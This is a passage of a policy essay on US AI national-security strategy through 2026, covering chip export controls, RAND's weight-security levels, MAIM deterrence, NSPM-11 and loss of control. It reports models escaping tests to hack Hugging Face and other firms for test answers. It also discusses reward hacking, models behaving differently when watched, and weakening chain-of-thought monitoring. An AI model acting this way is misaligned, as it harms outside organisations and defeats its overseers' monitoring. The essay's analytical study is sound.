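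The companies had argued in their statement the day before that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until people can fix it. Secrecy also does less harm than usual here, because whichever algorithm is weak, the advice is to move to the new standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027. Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to complete theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

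The government responded by strengthening the target. Neither the agencies nor the companies announced a delay to the models that had found the weaknesses, but the companies restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards against misuse.

### Uptake by December 2026

| Degree of uptake | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Yes, under both Biden and Trump | Yes, under both Biden and Trump |
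| Defined | In Biden's order, until Trump revoked it | By a classified threshold |
| Assigned | The science council is to study it | The NSA, CISA, the Treasury and others, with deadlines |
| Given money or legal force | Small State Department grants, but no duty to test models | Binding directives to federal agencies and one use of export controls, but voluntary tests for companies |

In cybersecurity, the Trump administration has accepted that models give attackers real help and that testers can measure that help. It has removed a model from the market only once, for less than three weeks. Its standing policy is to ask for early access to models and use the time to repair systems.

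Officials still repeat the warning about biological weapons, but it influences policy less than it did in 2024. They have set no public threshold for biological uplift and no procedure for handling a model that exceeds one. For now they rely on the biosecurity plans that companies promised under the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

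## The argument from rivalry: racing China and guarding models from theft

A model that can break into computers or weaken cryptography is as useful to a government as to a criminal, so officials who accept the argument from hostile use soon ask which country will have such models first. Many safety researchers had already asked this because they thought sufficiently advanced AI might give its owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Some concluded that the United States and China should slow down together, and others that the United States had to develop such AI first.

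### One premise, two conclusions

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they set out the case for it in four assumptions:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls it while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
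4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

People from the AI safety field helped popularize this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote both men and accept their premise about military advantage for the sake of argument, but argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If a system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, its makers would be in mortal danger if they lost control of it. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system would have enough power at home to override democratic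 checks. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if progress were very fast, since rivals could keep up with slower progress, and that control is most likely to fail when progress is fast.

Supporters of racing respond to concerns about control by arguing that slower AI progress could also slow alignment research, because researchers need capable models to study and future models may do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A race also makes it harder to stop development, and a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from pausing.

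They use simple payoff tables to show how these points change the decision. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| View of the race | Neither side races | Only one side races | Both sides race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
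| After also doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In the second row, a race is more harmful, but each side's best choice is the same. In the third row, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

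That still does not quite justify restraint. With the numbers in the third row, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Even a small suspicion that the rival will race therefore favours racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, such as benefits from cooperation, penalties for cheating or the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. The calculation would also change if a race were likely to end in extinction, because losing to a rival might then be less bad than racing.

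The two camps disagree mainly about the fourth assumption. Supporters of racing treat the rival's decision as fixed, while their opponents think it depends on what the United States does and on whether each side can check the other. The published evidence gives the opponents some support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judged in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But a treaty would need strong inspection and penalties, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing one.

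### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that crossed both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the bureau dropped the data-rate test, which brought the A800 under the controls.

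The government's reasons for the rule would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. The bureau cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

Safety researchers had further reasons to like the controls. Governments can count and track chips far more easily than ideas, and a country with a comfortable lead can afford to delay a dangerous model. There is also a personal link through Saif Khan, who recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021 while at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and later worked on technology at the National Security Council. But the 2021 commission on AI had made a similar recommendation, and the military case was strong enough by itself, so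 it would be a mistake to credit the rule to worries about superintelligence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its reporting rule. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the new rule before companies had to comply. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had long argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials who want to beat China can therefore argue for withholding chips if they measure the lead in computing power, or for selling them if they measure it in market share.

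### RAND's study of model theft

A lead also disappears if a rival copies the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo, Jeff Alstott and others, examined how companies could prevent this. It focused on weights because they contain the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. It cited estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would therefore avoid nearly all the expense and could use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

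Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so a large transfer is noticeable, whereas an engineer can memorize a training method and leave with it. Most employees who work with a model don't need to read its weights directly.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior people then at frontier AI companies. The study identified 38 ways to steal weights, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists in nine categories. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and breaking into buildings. RAND included a method if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for attacks that were not public.

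The study then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Roughly what they can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
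| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

At the lower levels, a company mostly needs good ordinary security. To reach level 3, it must keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and let staff use a model only through software that can't release the weights. The highest levels require isolated networks and specialized hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running. According to SecurityWeek, the study concluded that current methods probably can't secure future models that must interact with the internet. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that people generally placed AI companies at levels 2 to 3, and that no quick fix would get them to 4 or 5.

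The study's estimates of which attackers could use which methods were rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts scored fewer than half of the methods. The study also left out training methods and other research secrets. A later RAND report applied the five levels to these "algorithmic insights" and found 44 ways to steal them.

The study appealed to security agencies because it described AI risk as espionage, which they already knew how to fight. An official could accept nearly all of it without believing that AI might escape control. Safety researchers also had reasons to agree. A thief can strip a model of its safeguards, and a company that decides not to release a dangerous model achieves little if someone steals it. Controls that stop a spy from copying terabytes of data would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety,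 made Nevo's summary of the study, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a core reading.

RAND consulted widely for the study. In the acknowledgments, it thanked Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom the US AI Safety Institute had hired, and Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who had both held senior cybersecurity posts in the Biden White House. It warned that not all the experts supported every recommendation. Still, few other proposals in this field had input from so many people whose work they would affect.

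### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The centre had organized the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. It now argued, in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, was "inescapably a matter of national security".

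The strategy has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and national competitiveness. The part on deterrence drew the most attention. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works roughly like this:

- If one state builds superintelligence alone, it might use it to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
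- Rival states will therefore treat such a project as a threat to their survival.
- They can find out about the project and damage it, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.
- Each state expects this, so none of them makes the attempt.

This third answer to the race problem makes racing alone unattractive without requiring trust or a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that it could buy time for alignment research and diplomacy, but they also raise serious objections.

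The threat works only if every important state believes it. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is near, or doesn't expect an attack, may cross a line it didn't know existed. The line is also hard to place because AI systems improve gradually, without a visible event like a missile test. If one side wrongly concluded its rival was training a forbidden model in a particular building, it might bomb the building and start a war between nuclear powers.

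Deterrence would also weaken over time. As researchers found more efficient methods and learned to spread training across many sites, there would be fewer large targets to attack. And if data centres became very hard to hack, the only credible threat left would be missiles.

That last objection shows that MAIM conflicts with RAND's advice. Many of the defences that keep spies from stealing weights also keep saboteurs out. MAIM depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, so every American lab that reached security level 5 would make it less stable. A government could try to prevent theft while tolerating some exposure to sabotage, but no security agency is likely to accept such an instruction.

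Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examined MAIM by reducing it to three claims and two conclusions. It helps to separate MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. Katzke and Futerman had made much the same prediction three months earlier, but concluded that states should negotiate an agreement they could verify.

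### A safety group's advice to the White House

The same month, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, sent recommendations to the Trump administration, which had asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. In its summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, the group said the United States had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". The summary doesn't mention extinction or alignment.

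The group also changed the idea of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage is mutual, so it restrains an American project as much as a Chinese one. In the submission, the United States and its allies deter "strategic competitors" but nobody deters the United States, so an official could adopt this version without accepting any limit on American AI.

Two months after Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting rule, the group also asked for stronger reporting requirements for American developers. This request came directly from the older safety agenda, but the group listed it under deterrence, as a way for the government to see new capabilities and risks.

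The administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, presents AI as a contest for global dominance and tells agencies to remove rules that slow developers down. It also supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand. The table compares the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's requests with what followed.

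| Request in March 2025 | What officials did |
|---|---|
| Compulsory location checks on advanced chips | The plan told agencies to explore such checks |
| Possibly refocus the AI Safety Institute on enforcing export controls | The administration renamed it and kept it testing models |
| Collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI | The plan called for this, and so did Trump's 2026 memorandum |
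| Develop cyberattack capabilities to deter risky foreign AI projects | No public sign of a programme for this purpose |
| Stronger reporting requirements for American developers | Not in the plan; voluntary early access followed in 2026 |
| Easier immigration for AI experts | Not in the plan |
| Make more chips at home and secure drone and robot supplies | The plan supported more chip production and a review of drone and robot supply chains |

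The overlap is considerable, but it doesn't show that the submission had much effect. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and members of Congress were already interested in chip location checks. The administration took up the requests that strengthened the United States against China and passed over the one that would have placed a new duty on American AI companies. The immigration request would have helped the country compete but also failed, probably because it conflicted with another of Trump's priorities.

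The plan also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other countries would build on American technology. This is consistent with guarding models from theft if companies release only their less dangerous models, but the plan didn't say which models were too dangerous to release.

### Theft and distillation in the 2026 memorandum

By 2026 officials were also worried about distillation, a way to copy a model without stealing it. A developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy acquires much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American systems, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

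Two months later Trump signed the memorandum that replaced Biden's. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The deadline was 3 October. The partnerships can cover:

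- intelligence about threats, and joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and digital security at data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Much of this is the kind of help a company would need to approach RAND's highest security levels. Trump assigned the job to named agencies and set a deadline, but companies can decline the help, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of security.

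Distillation is harder to prevent than theft. A company could keep its weights secure and still lose much of its lead, because rivals could train their models on any useful answer it sells. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and limit how much of a model's reasoning users can see, but they can't stop selling answers. Distillation also weakens the case for racing. If rivals can copy each advance within months, a country that sacrifices safety for speed takes on extra danger for a short lead.

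Trump also promised in the memorandum to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The phrase resembles Bostrom's, but "decisive advantage" is also ordinary military language, so the resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing. The aim matters more than the wording because it shows that the administration has, at least in public, rejected the mutual half of MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected rivals to prevent such an advantage by sabotage, and the memorandum tells agencies to help harden the data centres those rivals would attack.

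### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that the language of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such language makes cooperation look naive and encourages developers to neglect safety. If the other side believes it, they may start to race in self-defence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to explain the mechanism. When a state announces that it intends to win, its rival has more reason to expect that holding back will leave it with nothing, and so more reason to race. The prediction of a race then becomes self-fulfilling. This is plausible, and American leaders have made such announcements. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the mechanism is hard to test, because a rival that had always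 intended to race would behave the same way as one that American speeches had frightened into racing.

The usual reply is that rivals won't wait. China wants advanced AI for economic and military reasons, and milder speeches in Washington wouldn't change that. A country that wrongly holds back could lose its independence, while one that wrongly races can slow down later. This is the strongest argument for racing while no reliable inspection system exists. It fails if a race is likely to end in loss of control over AI, because the country may then have no chance to slow down. It also supports less than its advocates often claim. Katzke and Futerman distinguish between keeping a general technological lead over China and racing to superintelligence, and a country can do the first without the second.

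### Lower safety standards for military AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, makes a different criticism. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety groups have used an imagined arms race and speculative extinction risks to deploy military AI that does not meet established safety standards.

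They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept. This approach survived the nuclear arms race. It also gave engineers numerical limits they could test against. For example, under the strictest of four standard levels for safety equipment, a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

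Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the AI industry's use of the same vocabulary. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. AI companies have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or defining a catastrophe. They have also used results from general ability tests to justify military uses, although a good score on puzzles is weak evidence of how often a model will misidentify a target. An official who recognizes the terms may assume that the company has met the engineering standards behind them.

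This is convincing as a criticism of military testing. In its 2026 memorandum, the White House requires agencies to test AI systems and make them reliable, but the public text sets no acceptable failure rate. The White House also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the memorandum a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

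But the accusation against safety groups is too broad. It fits Amodei and Schmidt, who have used competition with China to argue for faster adoption of AI in defence, but not researchers such as Katzke and Futerman, who oppose the race because of the same catastrophic risks that Khlaaf and Myers West call speculative. Officials also had their own reasons for wanting military AI quickly, and would probably have pursued it without encouragement from people worried about extinction.

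### What safety researchers gained and lost

The rivalry argument brought safety researchers practical help with security. In 2023 companies were mainly left to prevent model theft themselves, but by mid-2026 the NSA and three other parts of the national security establishment had orders to help. This is valuable on almost any view of AI risk, because a developer can't reliably withhold a model it can't protect. Researchers can claim a fair share of the credit, because they had worked out what protecting a model would require before most officials were asking. They also benefited from the chip controls, which slowed a competitor without speeding up American labs, though researchers did less to bring those about.

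In return, they lost control over how the lead would be used. In the safety version of the argument, a country gets ahead so that it has time to be careful, and might delay a model until researchers can show that it is safe. Neither the Action Plan nor the memorandum commits the government to use any of its lead that way. Companies also used the argument. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt America in the race with China.

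The framing also shifted attention to a threat from abroad. If the main risk is that China gets a powerful model, an American model that evades its operators looks like a technical fault in a project that must continue. Tighter security limits who may examine a model, which can make such a fault harder for outsiders to find.

Safety groups could have asked for protection against theft without promising that it would help America win. RAND's study came close to doing this, treating states as possible thieves and leaving it to others to say who should lead. In March 2025 the Action Fund went much further toward that promise, perhaps because the new administration had shown little interest in safety for its own sake. That may have been the only way to be heard, but it left the group poorly placed to argue later that the United States should slow down.

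## The argument from loss of control

A lab could keep its best model safe from every foreign spy and still fail to control it. Researchers who worry about this usually argue in five steps:

1. AI systems will become capable enough to do consequential work alone for long periods.
2. Training may give them aims that nobody intended.
3. Their developers may not notice.
4. If such a system gets out of human control, people may never regain it.
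5. Governments should therefore act before that happens.

The argument doesn't obviously belong to any of the agencies that monitor terrorists or foreign rivals, because it involves neither.

### Why researchers think it could happen

The concern about capability centres on the automation of AI research. Paul Christiano, whom the US AI Safety Institute had hired in 2024, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives his reasons and describes a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement gives a company more and better artificial researchers, which produce the next improvement. If the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the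 transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano's own guess is several months to several years, and he calls the evidence on the loop's strength very uncertain.

The worry about unintended aims comes from how companies train AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with high scores, such as passing the test by any available means. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the two main ways developers try to prevent this. In one, another AI system usually scores the model's actions against written principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't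 cover. In the other, developers train the model on examples of good conduct and hope it generalizes. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to reach the goal.

OpenAI tries to catch such failures mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company scores only the result, so training does not directly reward the model for leaving bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Pachocki reported that this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at managing their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

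Dan Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models understand their circumstances so well that developers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Selsam expects alignment scores to rise like the scores on every other benchmark, whether or not the models are aligned. If so, officials can't wait for better tests to settle whether models are aligned. But the argument is hard to refute, because bad behaviour in a test supports it and good behaviour doesn't count against it. Evidence from inside the models might help resolve this, and OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, though Pachocki did not present them as a finished solution.

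The harm could be permanent because a system that could overpower people would have many new ways to reach its goals and no reason to hand control back. Christiano expects that if companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, people will lose control of it permanently, and most of them could die. He put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were personal judgments, not the output of a model. Even someone who thinks these estimates are ten times too high has a reason to act early. Governments learned to regulate aircraft and medicines largely from accidents, but nobody would be in a position to learn from an accident of this kind.

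There is less agreement about what governments should do. Pachocki wants them to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into compulsory standards, which auditors, agencies or international bodies would enforce. He also thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against everyone else's. A government might make matters worse if it could slow only its own most careful companies, so the case for acting early depends partly on whether it can slow the others too.

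### Malfunctions, attackers and autonomous weapons

Officials already have offices and rules for three dangers that sound similar.

| Danger | Source of the harmful aim | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malfunction | None; the system fails at its task | Software misreads a sensor and a drone crashes | Testing and repair |
| Hostile use | A person or a state | A gang uses a model to break into a bank | Restricted access and stronger defences |
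| Autonomous weapon | A commander, although the weapon picks the individual target | A drone finds and attacks a vehicle with no further human decision | Rules on when commanders may use it |
| Loss of control | The system itself, as a by-product of training | A model breaks into outside computers to score better on a test | Alignment research, monitoring and limits on development |

Loss of control is a separate problem from weapon autonomy, because a weapon that selects its own targets may be perfectly obedient and a model may be out of control without having a weapon. Unlike a malfunctioning system, a misaligned one may do its job extremely well, so ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and loss of control to blur. An agent that someone has trained and told to commit crimes may go well beyond what that person wanted.

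### A close reading of Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, about five weeks before the first of the summer's incidents. It governs how the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies buy and use AI. The White House built it on four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies get the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they draw on commercial and open-source systems from many suppliers.
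- Assurance: every system they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".
- Accountability: they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for compliance.

The White House defined all four terms under assurance. Two of them, reliability and robustness, are standard engineering terms for whether a system keeps performing under given or unexpected conditions. The other two are closer to the researchers' subject.

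Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The word "internal" suggests that the drafter cared about more than results. Steerability is close to what Pachocki calls goal alignment, which means that an AI system tries to accomplish the goal in front of it. But when Pachocki talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment. A model with value alignment would act honestly and decently when its instructions were unclear or in conflict, and whether or not it believed people were watching.

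The White House didn't ask for value alignment, and the armed forces have reason not to want too much of it, since a model with firm principles of its own might refuse a lawful order. The memorandum leaves such judgments to the chain of command, which the White House defined as a succession of individuals with lawful authority. Researchers would answer that a model isn't really steerable either if it follows orders only while it thinks someone is checking. The definition doesn't settle whether agencies must check for such behavior.

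Controllability means that people can watch how a system runs and what it produces, and can step in to correct it. This is a stricter requirement than the off switch in the Pentagon's 2020 principles, because it also requires someone to monitor the system. In principle, it would rule out a system that hid what it was doing. However, the White House treated controllability as a property that testers can confirm, and the public text does not warn them that a model may behave differently during the test.

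The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has a similar gap. It covers "performance degradation" and the loss or spillage of data, including through malfunctions and attacks. It doesn't cover an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong aim, because that agent's performance hasn't degraded. The definition also ends with "recovery", which assumes that recovery is possible.

| Researchers' premise | Treatment in the public memorandum |
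|---|---|
| Systems will act alone for long periods | Partly accepted: a yearly review of the autonomous weapons directive because AI is changing fast, but nothing on AI that does AI research |
| Training may produce unintended aims | Partly accepted: systems must be steerable and agencies must prioritize research on this, with no account of why steering might fail |
| Developers may not notice | Partly accepted: monitoring and testing, with no mention of deception |
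| The harm could be beyond repair | Absent |
| Governments should act first | Accepted only for systems that security agencies adopt |

The public text therefore doesn't cover a model that a company is still training or using in-house. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may cover more.

The research order requires agencies to prioritize work on technologies for all four qualities, "in fulfillment of mission requirements", if Congress provides the money. The White House named no lead agency, budget or deadline for this work, but it did set deadlines for related tasks. The defence secretary had until 3 September to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and intelligence and defence officials had until 3 October to give the White House a joint strategy on AI risk and standard methods for testing AI systems.

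Much of what the White House wrote about control is instead about whether the government or its supplier controls the system. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. In the White House's *Fact Sheet*, officials blamed Biden's memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". This is a reasonable military concern, since a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model after delivery may also need permission to disable the model.

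Trump's memorandum replaced Biden's entirely. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarizes the earlier text as giving priority to AI safety, security and talent. Biden had also asked the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own, which is close to the researchers' concern. Trump's public text has no equivalent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the 2021 commission on AI, objected to the new memorandum on other grounds. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

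### The incidents of July and August 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills that July when two of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune's (2026) timeline.

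Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI again to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 recorded actions. Most of those actions achieved nothing, but together they produced a way in. OpenAI disclosed its models' role the following week.

Within days Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). By late September Anthropic had reported a fourth. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

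These models had attacked real organizations that had nothing to do with the tests, so sceptics could no longer say, as they could for years, that models misbehaved only in staged exercises. In Common Dreams, the forecaster Peter Wildeford distinguished such attacks from hostile use, saying that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm."

The incidents confirm the premise that agents can do complicated work without human help. The evidence on unintended aims is more mixed, because OpenAI's models were still trying to do well on the test they had been given, though by means nobody had authorized. Selsam thinks nobody would have predicted, even with full knowledge of the mistakes in the set-up, that some of the rogue agents would sacrifice themselves for the group. Pachocki noted that the agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't try to trick people, although they broke other limits.

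The early accounts leave out whether OpenAI noticed the breach before Hugging Face did. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, suggested that Congress ask about this. If OpenAI didn't notice first, the incident would be much stronger evidence that developers can lose track of their own models. None of the incidents tested the premise about irreversible harm.

Experts also told Fortune that the models might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development temporarily. If they were right, this voluntary rule failed in the situation it was meant to cover.

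### Who pressed Washington to respond

On 29 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at the four companies had asked for Washington's help with a plan to slow AI development. IAPS warned that policymakers' knowledge of the attack would depend on what the companies chose to tell them. It added that a company has to supply little more than a summary, even when an incident is serious enough to trigger the state reporting laws.

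Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a national version of the California and New York laws that would require companies to report incidents and the risks of models they use internally. The requirement on internal models is relevant here because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. Neither bill has become law, and the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents prompted them.

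It is harder to name a senior official who changed position because of the incidents, but the administration did change what it asked companies to look for. Trump's June order on frontier models addressed people using AI for cyberattacks. By the end of September, he was asking companies to stop models from hacking on their own. His view of regulation moved much less. On 29 September, Vice President JD Vance was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

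### Warnings from lab staff in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

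Coxon's evidence was narrower than his conclusion. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said there sometimes felt like an "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pressing ahead. By his account, the argument from rivalry was weakening caution at a lab known for being cautious.

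*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply may carry more weight because he stayed at the company. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

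Selsam's warning reached India, where the Telugu-language outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported it on 15 September. The warning differs from the others on the remedy. Selsam welcomed calls for outside oversight and international coordination, but argued that moving more carefully would not be enough. If models behave well whenever they suspect a test, an outside evaluator will see the same good behaviour the company sees.

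These warnings went straight to the public rather than through a hearing or an advisory board, so no official had to ask for them or answer them. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left readers frightened without telling them what to do. That criticism is fair for Coxon's post but less fair for the September warnings as a whole, since Pachocki had called two days earlier for voluntary slowdowns and then shared safety standards.

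### The White House accord

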